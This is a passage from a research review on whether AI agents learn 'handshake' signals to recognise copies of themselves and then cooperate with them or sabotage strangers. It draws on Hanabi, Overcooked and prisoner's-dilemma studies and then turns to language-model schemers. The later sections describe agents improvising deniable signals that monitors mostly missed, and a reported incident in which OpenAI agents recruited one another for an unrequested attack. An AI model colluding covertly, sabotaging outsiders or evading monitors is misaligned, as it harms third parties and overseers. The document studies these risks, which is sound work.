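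Separate training runs don't always diverge this much. Rainbow, a second type of agent in *The Hanabi Challenge*, learned nearly the same strategy in every run, possibly because it could remember only the last action and so had few conventions to choose from. However, *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2020) found that Rainbow agents cooperated badly with simple rule-based players they had not met in training.

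Hu and colleagues repeated the pairing experiment with stronger agents and tested two remedies. One was Other-Play, which shuffles the colors in Hanabi. The other was an extra training task in which agents predicted whether each of their cards was playable, which encouraged them to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained agents |
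|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both remedies | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with familiar partners hardly changed, so the private conventions had given these agents almost no advantage. The agents had learned them because nothing in self-play discouraged it. One self-play agent hinted a particular color to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Even with Other-Play, one agent came to use a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colors couldn't remove this convention because its meaning didn't depend on which color was hinted.

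Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) call such conventions "handshakes" in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They tried to avoid them by training a series of agents. The first learned to play with a partner that moved at random, so its partner's moves could carry no hidden meaning, and each later agent learned to play with the one before it. When they trained the agents one after another, arbitrary handshakes still formed, because each agent adapted too closely to a partner that no longer changed. Training all the agents at the same time largely avoided this.

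"Handshake" has a looser meaning here than in evolutionary game theory. A Hanabi agent doesn't check whether its partner belongs to the same group, and it does badly with strangers because they misunderstand each other. The cook in Overcooked, by contrast, reacts to a missing signal by ruining the meal. A low cross-play score alone doesn't show whether an agent mistreats strangers or misreads them.

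### When the agents' interests conflict

Most experiments on emergent communication give all the agents the same goal, so a sender never has a reason to lie. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, lists only one study in which agents competed with no common goal. Researchers know more about agents whose interests partly conflict.

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divided a pile of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own secret value for each kind of item. They took turns making proposals, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest one. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The turn limit varied randomly between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit the first agent could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

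In one version, the agents saw each other's proposals, which were binding once accepted. In another, the proposals stayed hidden, and the agents could only send non-binding messages made of symbols with no preset meaning. Some pairs were selfish, with each agent rewarded for the value of its own items, while others were "prosocial", with each agent rewarded for the sum of both agents' values.

Selfish agents learned to compromise when they could see binding proposals, but they made no use of cheap talk (non-binding messages). They mostly sent one symbol over and over, and they achieved 75 percent of the best possible joint reward with cheap talk, compared with 77 percent without any communication. Prosocial agents, which were rewarded for the joint outcome, achieved 99 percent with cheap talk and 95 percent without communication. A separate program could work out the second agent's secret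 values 81 percent of the time from prosocial agents' messages, but only 25 percent of the time from selfish agents' messages, where guessing would give about 20 percent.

Cao and colleagues suspected that selfish agents ignored the messages partly because they had no memory of earlier games, so neither could punish the other for lying. This fits the evolutionary models, in which retaliation protects a handshake only if the players keep meeting.

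Agents with conflicting interests can still learn to communicate to some extent, though. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) uses a game in which the amount of conflict can be adjusted. The sender is given a random point on a circle as its target and sends a message to the receiver, which then picks a point. The receiver's target is a fixed angle away from the sender's, and each agent loses more the farther the chosen point is from its target. When the angle is 0 degrees, the agents share a target, and when it is 180 degrees, whatever one gains the other loses.

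A sender gains from full honesty only if its target and the receiver's target are less than 90 degrees apart. A receiver that knows nothing will pick a point that is, on average, 90 degrees from the sender's target. A receiver that knows the sender's target exactly can choose its own target, which leaves the sender off by the angle between the two. In the experiments, agents communicated less as their interests diverged, but standard learning methods still produced some communication when the conflict was only partial.

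Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation, in which a message changes what the receiver does but only the sender benefits. When they modified the negotiation game of Cao and colleagues so that both sides could gain from talking, selfish agents did learn to communicate. Communication therefore seems to depend on whether each agent benefits when the message gets through, which can be the case even when the agents are selfish.

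Two agents can also share interests that conflict with someone else's. Suppose a software company sets prices for several competing shops and trains its agents to maximize the shops' combined profit. These agents share a reward, like Cao and colleagues' prosocial negotiators, so they should find it easy to develop signals, at the expense of the shops' customers. Nobody in the experiments is in the customers' position, because the negotiators divide food that belongs to nobody else and a Hanabi team has no opponent. The experiments show that agents can invent arbitrary signals, but not whether agents would use them against a third party.

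Another experiment by Cao and colleagues comes closer to recognition. They trained one agent with a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial, and in some runs gave each community member a name tag that the agent could see. The agent learned from behavior alone which names belonged to selfish partners and which to prosocial ones. In one setup, tags raised a selfish agent's reward against a prosocial partner from 81 to 96 percent of the maximum. But the researchers had supplied the tags, and the selfish agent used them to take more from prosocial partners. A handshake would instead identify partners to cooperate with.

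The only community that developed a useful language had no identity tags. Cao and colleagues suspect that prosocial agents with tags could already tell whom they were dealing with and so did not need messages. If so, a learned recognition signal is most useful to agents when identities are hidden.

### Signaling through ordinary actions

Agents can communicate without a message channel if they can see each other's actions. In Hanabi, discarding or playing a card can inform a partner who knows the convention. Bridge players likewise use their bids, which are supposed to settle the contract, to describe their hands.

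HatBot, a Hanabi program that uses conventions designed by people, shows how much information a single ordinary move can carry. It combines recommendations for all the other players into one hint, and each player can work out their own part because they can see everyone else's cards. A later program based on a similar idea averaged 24.89 points out of 25 with five players. The best learning agent in *The Hanabi Challenge* averaged only 16.80, so its conventions were far less efficient.

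Learning agents do sometimes turn ordinary moves into signals on their own. When Cao and colleagues' prosocial negotiators could see each other's proposals but had no symbols to send, they began using the proposals to share information as well as to make offers. This was slower than signaling with symbols. In games of random length, these agents did slightly worse than pairs that couldn't communicate at all, but they did better when they always had the full ten turns.

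These negotiators shared a reward. Among players with conflicting interests, the best example of an action signal is still Knight and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma strategy, which opens with cooperate, cooperate, defect. Unlike Cao and colleagues' selfish agents, it had many rounds in which to punish a cheat. Knight and colleagues also produced it by simulated evolution over whole strategies, so an agent learning from its own rewards might not find such an opening.

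## Do agents use learned signals to favour partners who share them?

Agents have used learned signals to favour partners who share them in two kinds of experiments. In one, researchers used simulated evolution to select prisoner's dilemma strategies that could take over a population. In the other, they trained neural networks to score highly with their own partner and badly with everyone else. Both produced agents that treated outsiders worse, sometimes lowering their own scores by doing so. But both experiments rewarded this behaviour, so it is unclear how far the results apply to agents that firms train for ordinary work.

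### Machines bred to take over a population

The strategy that opens with cooperate, cooperate, defect comes from Knight and colleagues. They measured success with a Moran process, which models evolution in a population of constant size. Every member plays a 200-round match against every other member. One member, chosen with probability proportional to its total score, then produces a copy of itself, and a random member disappears. These steps repeat until every member has the same strategy. A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it is the one left. If two strategies always earn the same score, a single newcomer among 13 residents has a 1 in 14 chance of taking over.

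Knight and colleagues ran this process 1,000 times for each of the 13,366 possible pairs of their 164 strategies, at every population size from 2 to 14 and from several starting mixes. They also trained three new strategies for it. Each was a finite state machine, a small table of rules that determines the machine's next move and next state from its current state and its partner's last move. An evolutionary algorithm varied the tables and kept those with the highest average fixation probability. In every trial, half the population were copies of the candidate and the other half played one of 150 existing strategies.

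| Machine | States | Population in training | Noise in training | Opening against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF1 | 16 | 12 | none | cooperate, cooperate, defect |
| TF2 | 16 | 10 | none | cooperate, defect, defect |
| TF3 | 8 | 8 | 1 percent | no handshake |

TF1 retaliates if a partner gives the right opening but later defects. Only one other strategy in the study got TF1 to cooperate, and that took about 20 rounds. TF2 defects against nearly every strategy, but it cooperates with Fortress3 and Fortress4, two older machines that happen to have a similar opening. A handshake identifies any agent that gives the signal, which can include agents with an entirely separate origin.

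TF3 will cooperate with any strategy, but after a few defections it defects for the rest of the match. Noise, which occasionally turns a move into its opposite, may explain why TF3 has no handshake. At 1 percent noise, two copies of TF1 would fail to complete their three-move opening in about 6 percent of matches. But noise may not be the reason, because TF3 also had half as many states and a smaller training population, and there is only one machine for each setting. Knight and colleagues left the effect of noise for later work, but they cite an earlier strategy that was designed with an error-correcting handshake and resisted invasion well even in noisy populations.

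The handshaking strategies were the hardest to displace. The table shows how they performed in a population of 14, averaged over all opponents. If the newcomer and the residents always earned the same, the newcomer would displace the residents 7.1 percent of the time.

| Resident strategy | Chance that a lone newcomer takes over | Rank at resisting invasion | Rank at invading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy (handshake written by people) | 0.16 percent | 1 | 23 |
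| TF1 (evolved handshake) | 0.27 percent | 2 | 46 |
| TF2 (evolved handshake) | 0.51 percent | 3 | 30 |
| TF3 (no handshake) | 4.1 percent | 13 | 16 |

The reason is that a Moran process rewards relative success. Suppose 13 residents open as TF1 does and then defect against anyone who fails to match, while one newcomer plays tit for tat. With the usual payoffs, each resident scores 7,384 in total and the newcomer 2,639, so the newcomer is only about a third as likely to reproduce as any one resident. If the residents had cooperated with it, all 14 would have scored 7,800 and been equally likely to reproduce. Refusing to cooperate therefore lowers each resident's score by about 5 percent and the newcomer's by about two thirds. The same strictness makes handshakers poor invaders, because a lone one among 13 tit-for-tat players scores 2,704, while each of the others scores 7,403.

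In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies for a different goal, which was to earn as many points as possible against a collection of more than 170 opponents. These strategies won standard tournaments and were among the best invaders in the later study, where one of them took over a population of 14 from a single copy 21 percent of the time. But the finite state machines among them had no handshake, and Knight and colleagues conclude that the training objective caused the handshakes in TF1 and TF2.

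That seems right, because signaling was much more useful for takeover than for scoring points. A handshake in this game needs at least one defection, since most friendly strategies also begin with a long run of cooperation. Some strategies in the collection respond to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match, so signaling to them loses many points. A machine trained for points mostly met other strategies and had little to gain from signaling. A machine trained for takeover in a population of 12 initially played copies of itself in 5 of its 11 matches.

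### Handshakes that people wrote

Human designers had used the same method years earlier. Li and Kendall introduced Collective Strategy in *A strategy with novel evolutionary features for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* after noticing that the most successful entries in recent tournaments could identify their opponents.

The best-known of those entries came from the University of Southampton. In 2004, the organizers of a tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Robert Axelrod's original competition changed his rules by adding noise and inviting researchers to submit more than one program. Marginal Revolution's *Is tit-for-tat the best strategy in games?* (2004) quotes a press report that Southampton submitted 60 programs, which recognized one another by a known series of five to ten moves. The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004),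 quotes a team member saying that they had found a way for agents to "recognise and collude with one another despite the noise".

The team later explained its method in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007). Each program starts a match by playing a fixed code word, with 1 for cooperate and 0 for defect, whatever its opponent does. Ordinary members always cooperate with other members and defect against strangers. One program, the team leader, defects against members while they keep cooperating, so it gets 5 points a round and they get none. The leader plays tit for tat against strangers.

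A longer code word is harder to confuse with a stranger's moves but uses up more of the match. Rogers and colleagues found that the best length did not depend on team size or the number of competitors. Noise could flip a move, so they used error-correcting codes from telecommunications, which add enough redundancy that a receiver can recognize a slightly damaged signal. A team could usually raise its leader's chances of winning even when it made up less than 15 percent of the entrants.

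Li, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed strategies that combine a handshake with master and slave roles. They found that these strategies defeated tit for tat and other well-known strategies in an iterated prisoner's dilemma where agents play only their neighbors.

Knight and colleagues' machines have no leader or self-sacrificing members, because all copies of a machine have the same rules. Otherwise, the evolved and written handshakes are surprisingly similar. Knight and colleagues describe TF1 as functionally very similar to Collective Strategy. When they tried to evolve something like Collective Strategy in other kinds of program, they got similar results, including one that opened with defect, cooperate. Even an arbitrary signal can't lose too many points. Each extra defection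 loses points, and a defection in the first round provokes some opponents, so an opening such as cooperate-defect is natural for both written and evolved handshakes.

### Cooks that sabotage strangers

Neural networks have also learned to treat strangers badly, in games where doing so lowers their own team's score. The researchers who found this were trying to prevent it. Sarkar and colleagues wanted a varied set of cooks for the game Overcooked, so that they could train another agent to adapt to many styles of play and then test it with people. To get variety, they rewarded each new agent for being incompatible with the earlier ones. With the signs rearranged, a new policy π maximizes

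J(π, π) − αJ(π, π\*) + βM(π, π\*).

As before, J is the expected score of a pair of policies. π\* is the earlier agent that π currently works with best, and the weight α sets how strongly training penalizes success with that agent. The last term is a correction to discourage sabotage. If β is zero, an agent gains whenever a meal with a stranger goes wrong, and the easiest way to cause that is to ruin the meal deliberately.

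To sabotage only partners it did not train with, the agent has to identify them. In Sarkar and colleagues' illustration, it does this using the oddly placed plate. Two cooks trained together always complete the exchange, so in self-play they never see the plate left lying there. The first cook's response to a leftover plate therefore doesn't affect its self-play score, so training can make that response sabotage. The only loss is the few moves it takes to put the plate down and pick it up.

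Sarkar and colleagues measured the problem in a smaller game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five positions, and both must move one or two steps left or right at the same time. They earn a point if they land on the same spot and otherwise lose a little, depending on how far apart they are. A game lasts two moves, so a perfect score is 2.0. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, so it is never a sensible move. The researchers trained one pair by ordinary self-play, then trained a second using the formula above with different values of β.

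| Weight of the correction (β) | Self-play score | Score with the first pair's agents | Games with strangers in which a player stepped off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16 percent |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0 |

The 16 percent figure measures sabotage, not signals. A player might conceivably step off because its training had not prepared it for that position. Sarkar and colleagues take the sabotage as a sign of handshakes, and they point out that these agents also scored only 1.616 with their own partners, as they would if they used some of their moves to identify each other. The low score also shows that agents can use a handshake without losing much only when they have moves to spare. A signal in Balance Beam takes up half the game, whereas a cook can signal by putting down one plate among many and lose little.

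### Mixed-play

The correction in the formula is called mixed-play. Each mixed-play game starts with a phase of random length in which either the new agent or the earlier one, chosen at random each time, makes the move. The new agent then takes over both roles without notice and plays normally to the end. Training uses only this second part and rewards a high score in it.

Suppose the random phase leaves a plate untouched. Without mixed-play, an untouched plate would reliably mean that the partner was a stranger. With mixed-play, the agent may also see one when it is with its own partner, and sabotage would then lose it points. If β is large enough, cooking properly scores higher than sabotage in every situation the agent is likely to see.

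The weight matters because mixed-play also works against the variety that Sarkar and colleagues wanted. At a weight of 0.25, the players no longer stepped off the line, but they still made poor moves to stay incompatible with the first pair. At 1.0 they overcorrected, and in 24 percent of games with strangers they played as the first pair did. At 0.5 they played perfectly with each other and still had their own style. They also did best with a simple hand-written player that preferred to move left, a stand-in for a human with a different habit.

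In a test with 25 people, an agent trained on the varied cooks averaged 3.68 in one Overcooked kitchen if those cooks had learned with mixed-play, and 2.48 if they had not. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) proposes a related remedy, which is to start simulated self-play games from positions that arise only with unfamiliar partners.

Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that mixed-play assumes repeating a handshake would reduce the agents' reward. If agents can send messages without losing reward, they can identify each other again after every switch, and sabotage remains safe. When players can't see each other's actions at all, a handshake is impossible, so mixed-play is unnecessary.

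### Hanabi players that throw the game

The best evidence that networks can learn to recognize copies of themselves comes from Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*. They trained agents in self-play for three quarters of the games. In the rest, each agent played with a fixed partner and received the opposite of the usual reward. The agents averaged nearly 24 of 25 points with copies of themselves and almost zero with the fixed partner.

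To distinguish sabotage from misunderstanding, Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card it could already tell was unplayable. The agents did this between 1.14 and 2.36 times a game, depending on their fixed partner, while good agents in ordinary self-play did it about 0.06 times. The agents with fixed partners were also responsible for 2.67 of the three mistakes that end a game, more than one would expect from a misunderstanding between equals.

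The agents also sabotaged other strangers. When Cui and colleagues paired them with agents that had played no part in their training, they still made 1.57 sabotaging plays a game and scored close to zero with nearly every partner. They had apparently learned to recognize themselves and sabotage everyone else, even though training had punished success with only one partner and they could have learned to play fairly with the rest. This is a handshake in the full sense, although the signal need not be one particular move. An agent might recognize a stranger from any hint that its own partner would not have given.

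Cui and colleagues' remedy also hides the partner's identity. At each training step, the algorithm simulates how the game might continue with either the agent itself or the fixed partner. If it picks the fixed partner, it also reinterprets the earlier moves as if that partner's policy had produced them, so the agent can't tell from the game's history whether success or failure will be rewarded. Agents trained this way made no more than 0.1 sabotages a game and still scored about 24 when paired with themselves. The method relies on hidden cards, because the same moves have to be compatible with more than one underlying situation. Sarkar and colleagues could not use it in Overcooked, where both cooks see the whole kitchen.

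### What the earlier remedies missed

Both remedies try to make strangers and partners look alike during training. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, argue that this can't be enough, because an agent can sabotage strangers without recognizing them. One of their examples is a single-move game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

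| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose an algorithm trains two pairs to do well in self-play and badly in cross-play. One pair could settle on A and C, the other on B and E. Each would score 1 with its own partner and 0 with a stranger. If the first pair's column player switches from C to D, that pair still earns 0.9, but a stranger who plays B now gets −1. Unless the algorithm gives cross-play very little weight, it will select D, even though D is worse than C whatever the partner does. Neither player has seen anything about the other, so there is no identity to hide. The policy harms strangers more than partners without using a signal, so it isn't a handshake.

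Lauffer and colleagues therefore restrict what an agent may learn. Its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner, meaning that no other policy would score higher with that partner. This excludes D. Their algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient, gives each agent a temporary training partner called a manipulator. The agent learns almost entirely by trying to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator still has the original goal of making the agents incompatible, but it can do so only by playing in ways that change what the agent learns. After training, the researchers discard the manipulators.

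In a small Overcooked kitchen, they compared this with Sarkar and colleagues' method, which includes mixed-play, and with the uncorrected approach.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatibility rewarded, no correction | 240 | 1.25 |
| With mixed-play | 220 | 2 |
| With Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

Agents from the first two methods blocked the plate dispenser so that a stranger could not finish a dish. The third result suggests that this kitchen has hardly any truly incompatible cooking styles, and that the low scores came from sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues also found sabotage in a coin-collecting game, where they had added a square that made both players lose points whenever either stood on it. Agents trained with mixed-play learned to stand on the square when playing with strangers, while those trained with Rational Policy Gradient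 avoided it.

This doesn't directly contradict the test with human players, because they played with an agent trained to imitate and combine the varied cooks, whereas Lauffer and colleagues paired the cooks with each other. But it means mixed-play can work in Balance Beam and fail elsewhere.

Lauffer and colleagues don't prove that Rational Policy Gradient always finds policies that meet their condition, and it made training about three times slower in their experiments. The condition also wouldn't exclude every handshake. A cook that sabotages whenever its plate is ignored is still playing a best response to a partner that always picks the plate up and expects the same signal, because the sabotage never happens with that partner. In practice, the lack of any reward for a stranger's failure seems to prevent handshakes. The condition would be weaker still in the repeated prisoner's dilemma,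 since defecting is a best response to anyone who always defects.

### Did the training objective cause the handshakes?

These experiments support a conclusion about collusion only if something outside the laboratory rewards the same behavior. The obvious objection is that the researchers rewarded it directly. Cui and colleagues' agents threw games with strangers because they were rewarded for losing with strangers as well as for winning with partners. Few firms would deliberately train a delivery robot or a coding assistant to fail when working with other firms' systems.

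Ordinary cooperative training seems to lack this incentive. An agent trained only in self-play never meets a stranger, so its training neither rewards nor punishes sabotaging one. It may still do badly with strangers through misunderstanding, though not always. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes driving agents from five separate training runs that did about as well with each other as with their own copies. Developers can also train agents to work with strangers. In *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026), a robot learns to take parcels from a partner that shares its reward, and in about half of the training episodes that partner may be an older version of the current one. Any delay lowers the shared reward, so the partner would lose reward by holding back the parcel to test the robot's identity.

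The objection is therefore strong for games of pure cooperation. In Overcooked, an agent that ruins a stranger's meal also ruins its own, so it would need some special reason to do it. The objection is weaker where agents benefit from harming outsiders. The bidding ring described earlier needs no inverted reward, because the bidders gain when the seller loses, and Robson's mutants didn't need one either. *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All*, in Nautilus, reports a model by the physicists Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel in which cooperation emerges among players who cooperate with some opponents and cheat others, without requiring genetic ties.

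Still, the machines that learned to maximize points in the prisoner's dilemma developed no handshake, even though they could have gained by exploiting unconditional cooperators. The main difference from Knight and colleagues' takeover training seems to have been how often the machines met their own kind. Takeover training started each candidate at half of the population, just above the share that handshakers need against tit for tat and far above the share they need against constant defectors. Handshakes are thus more likely to be beneficial when many of the agents are copies of one another, or when the outsiders are not worth cooperating with anyway.

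Some competitive settings combine these conditions with a reward for relative success, much as the Moran process does. The 2004 tournament, for example, gave its prize to the single best entry and let one team submit many entries, so Southampton could win even if most of its programs lost. A trading firm would select in a similar way if it ran many copies of one agent and kept whichever version won the largest share of the market. The firm might keep a version that dealt generously with its own copies and refused good trades with competitors, even if this lowered everyone's profits. This could happen without anyone at the firm asking for a handshake or checking how the agents behave toward strangers.

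## Do language model agents recognise and recruit partners, in tests and in deployment?

Language model agents can find a hidden partner when researchers tell them to look for one, and in July 2026 hundreds of agents at OpenAI recruited one another for a real attack that nobody had asked for. In the test, the agents that succeeded without advice hinted at their work and watched who responded. At OpenAI, the agents wrote openly to anyone who could read their message board. Neither case depended much on an arbitrary signal.

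Cao and colleagues' negotiating agents had to learn from reward what each symbol meant, but a language model can already use human language, and its training text includes many accounts of how conspirators find each other. It can try a hint, interpret the reply and adjust its next message within one conversation.

### Names and slang

The simplest evidence on conventions comes from a naming game. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a version for people in which two players see the same face, each propose a name for it, and both earn a reward if the names match. They then play with other partners, without seeing what the whole group has chosen. One name spread to everyone when the group mixed freely, but different names could persist in different parts of the network when players could meet only some of the others.

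Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied populations of language model agents in a related game, again with no leader and no view of the whole group. These agents also settled on shared conventions, and a group could develop a bias that its members did not have individually. In later work, Baronchelli and his colleagues found that changing the number of agents could strengthen, create or reverse a bias. An overseer who tests one copy of a model at a time could therefore miss what a population of copies will settle on.

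All the players in a naming game want to match, and there is no outsider to lose from it. The agents have a convention in Lewis's sense, but they don't use it to decide whom to cooperate with.

Agents agree on names less often when they are free to talk about anything. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Henry Price, Baronchelli and others, 2026) tracked the names that agents coined in about 2.6 million messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on. The names that spread through a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. In follow-up experiments, agents also made up labels for objects with no distinguishing features, and separate populations settled on different conventions. Such a label could reveal which population an agent comes from,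 so it could in principle serve as the signal in a handshake. The reported results cover which names spread, but not whether agents favored those who used them.

In September 2026, the AI lab Emergence reported that its agents had developed slang. The agents lived in simulated towns, where, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), they hold jobs, accumulate memories, spend a local currency and vote. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) had introduced the platform that runs these towns earlier that year in *Emergence World*, arguing that most tests of agents last minutes or hours, while autonomous systems may run for weeks or months.

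The lab followed eight populations of about ten agents each for days or weeks. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Agents in one town used "cold hands" to mean independent reviewers. Elsewhere, agents used "the ledger remembers" to warn that an agent's record could be held against it, and SmarterArticles reports more than five thousand uses of the phrase. Downes (2026) reports in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* that there was less slang when agents built on different models took part. One would expect this if copies of the same model pick up each other's expressions more easily.

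Some coverage went further, such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). Baronchelli cautions that there is no evidence of a wholly new language or of deliberate secrecy. The lab also ran each town only once, so it is unclear how reliably such slang appears.

*ИИ-агенты начали общаться на собственном языке*, a Russian-language summary of the Guardian's report, quotes the slang expert Tony Thorne, who thinks the agents' slang strengthens solidarity among its users and excludes outsiders. Here, outsiders are excluded only in that they can't follow the conversation. In a handshake, agents would also treat someone worse for not knowing the slang. None of these accounts describes such treatment, or any harm to someone outside the towns.

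### A test of finding a hidden partner

Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Who Else Is In?*, came closer to testing a handshake. They put three, five or seven agents in a simulated work channel, where they discussed a payment project and could all read every message. Two of the agents, the schemers, had a hidden second goal of finding each other without arousing suspicion. Neither knew how many of the others, if any, shared its role. The rest were told to do their work and speak up about anything suspicious. All the agents in a trial ran on the same model.

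Each trial lasted up to 15 rounds. In each round, every agent posted one message and could update private notes that carried over to the next round. At any point, a schemer could secretly name one agent as its partner or declare that it had none, but could not change its answer later. The trial succeeded only if the two schemers named each other. An accusation from a colleague would also have counted as a failure, but no colleague ever made one.

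If each schemer in a channel of N agents picked one of the others at random, both would be right with probability

1/(N − 1)².

That is 25 percent with three agents, 6.3 percent with five and 2.8 percent with seven.

Kaushik and colleagues wrote two versions of the schemers' instructions. One advised them to send messages that a fellow schemer could interpret but everyone else would take for ordinary work. The other gave them the same role and goal but no advice on how to signal. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, with 30 trials for each combination.

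| Model | Advice on signaling | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 70.0 | 43.3 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 93.3 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 90.0 | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | yes | 43.3 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Random guessing | | 25.0 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

Without advice, Gemini's schemers found each other in 45 of 90 trials, where random guessing would have produced about 10 successes. Claude's and GPT-5.1's schemers never did, but this doesn't mean they were incapable of it, since even random guessing would have produced seven or eight successes in the 30 trials with three agents. The schemers' private notes suggest that Claude often held back from signaling because it might be detected, and that GPT-5.1 mostly waited for its partner to reveal itself.

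With advice, Claude succeeded in 70 of 90 trials, more than either of the other models. It evidently had the ability but did not use it unprompted. GPT-5.1 improved clearly only in the smallest channel. With five agents, it succeeded in 4 of 30 trials. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in nine. With seven agents, it did no better than chance.

Even the schemers without advice were told that a partner might exist, that they should find it, and that success would open a private channel for sharing secrets such as an access key. The experiment therefore shows that a model can find a partner when instructed to, but not that it would look for one on its own. No pair colluded, because the trial ended once they had made their choices. The handshake's signal and recognition were present, but the conditional policy consisted only of naming a partner.

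The comparison with random guessing may also exaggerate how much the schemers achieved by signaling. Their instructions were much longer than their colleagues' and contained a lot about secrecy and detection. This alone might have made their messages similar enough for each to spot the other without a deliberate signal. Some agents may also name a partner whether or not one exists. Kaushik and colleagues checked for this with trials that had only one schemer, where the right answer was "none", and found that the models differed substantially in how well they judged whether they had a partner.

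The trials measure self-play, since a Gemini schemer always looked for another Gemini schemer. Copies of a model are likely to think of similar hints and notice the same ones. Hanabi agents that did well with their own copies often failed with unfamiliar agents, and the same could happen if a Gemini schemer had to find a Claude schemer. Kaushik and colleagues did not test mixed pairs. They also describe their comparison of model families as a snapshot, and newer models than the three they tested are already in use.

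### Hints rather than codes

To learn how the schemers found each other, Kaushik and colleagues had a language model summarize and sort the schemers' private notes. They analyzed all 180 sets from the Gemini trials that included no advice, two sets per trial. Most schemers worked a distinctive theme into the technical discussion and watched for another agent to take it up.

| Approach in the notes | Share of notes | Share that came from successful trials |
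|---|---|---|
| Returning to a distinctive word or topic | 83 percent | 55 percent |
| Proposing that two people work together | 8 percent | 93 percent |
| Holding back and behaving normally | 14 percent | 16 percent |
| All notes | 100 percent | 50 percent |

Some schemers used more than one approach, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. The success rates don't prove that one approach works better than another, because the agents chose their own approaches and only 15 sets of notes mentioned working in pairs.

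A typical exchange starts when a schemer raises a point that fits the project. If another agent elaborates on it, the first returns to the point more specifically, and both gradually become more confident that the other is a schemer. A single reply is weak evidence, since an ordinary engineer might also have made it, but several replies together are stronger. If a fellow schemer takes up a hint 60 percent of the time and an ordinary colleague 30 percent, each hint an agent takes up doubles the odds that it is a schemer, so three in a row turn even odds into 8 to 1. A larger channel has more colleagues who might take up several hints by chance, which may be one reason success fell as the channels grew.

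More arbitrary codes appeared only when the schemers had advice on signaling. Numbers or numerical patterns, often standing for the agent's identity, appeared in 33 of 100 sampled sets of notes from Gemini trials with advice, and in none of the 180 sets without it. Some schemers with advice also gave their messages a recurring structure, but nearly all of these were GPT-5.1 agents, and Kaushik and colleagues did not sort GPT-5.1's notes from the trials without advice in this way. The advice may not be the only cause of the codes, because the same instructions told schemers to keep a signaling plan in their notes.

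Codes don't seem to have worked especially well. Among the Gemini schemers with advice, those that used numerical codes succeeded 58 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those that used the language of pairing and mutual confirmation. That makes sense for agents that have never met, because a partner has to guess an arbitrary code, much as Hu and colleagues' players had to guess which of nine identical levers a stranger would pull. A hint about the project draws on knowledge that both agents already have.

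Kaushik and colleagues call these exchanges "deniable handshakes". The pairs improvised them rather than following a convention, because each trial began with no memory of the previous one. Agents that met repeatedly and remembered what had worked might turn a successful hint into a fixed signal, but this experiment did not test that. Monitors might detect a fixed signal more easily than a hint, since they missed most of the handshakes that Gemini's schemers improvised without advice.

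### Why a hint can be enough

In a second experiment, Kaushik and colleagues removed the search for a partner to study the messages alone. A schemer and a known accomplice start with 40 points each. The schemer sends the accomplice one message, and then each chooses to take from a third player, the victim, or to pass. A player who takes loses 10 points, and if both take, each also gains 50 points at the victim's expense.

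| | Accomplice takes | Accomplice passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Schemer takes** | 80 points each | schemer 30, accomplice 40 |
| **Schemer passes** | schemer 40, accomplice 30 | 40 points each |

For these two players, the game is much like a stag hunt, so the accomplice has little reason to suspect a trick. If the accomplice thinks the schemer will take with probability p, taking is better when

80p + 30(1 − p) > 40,

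which means that p must exceed only 0.2. Even weak evidence is enough.

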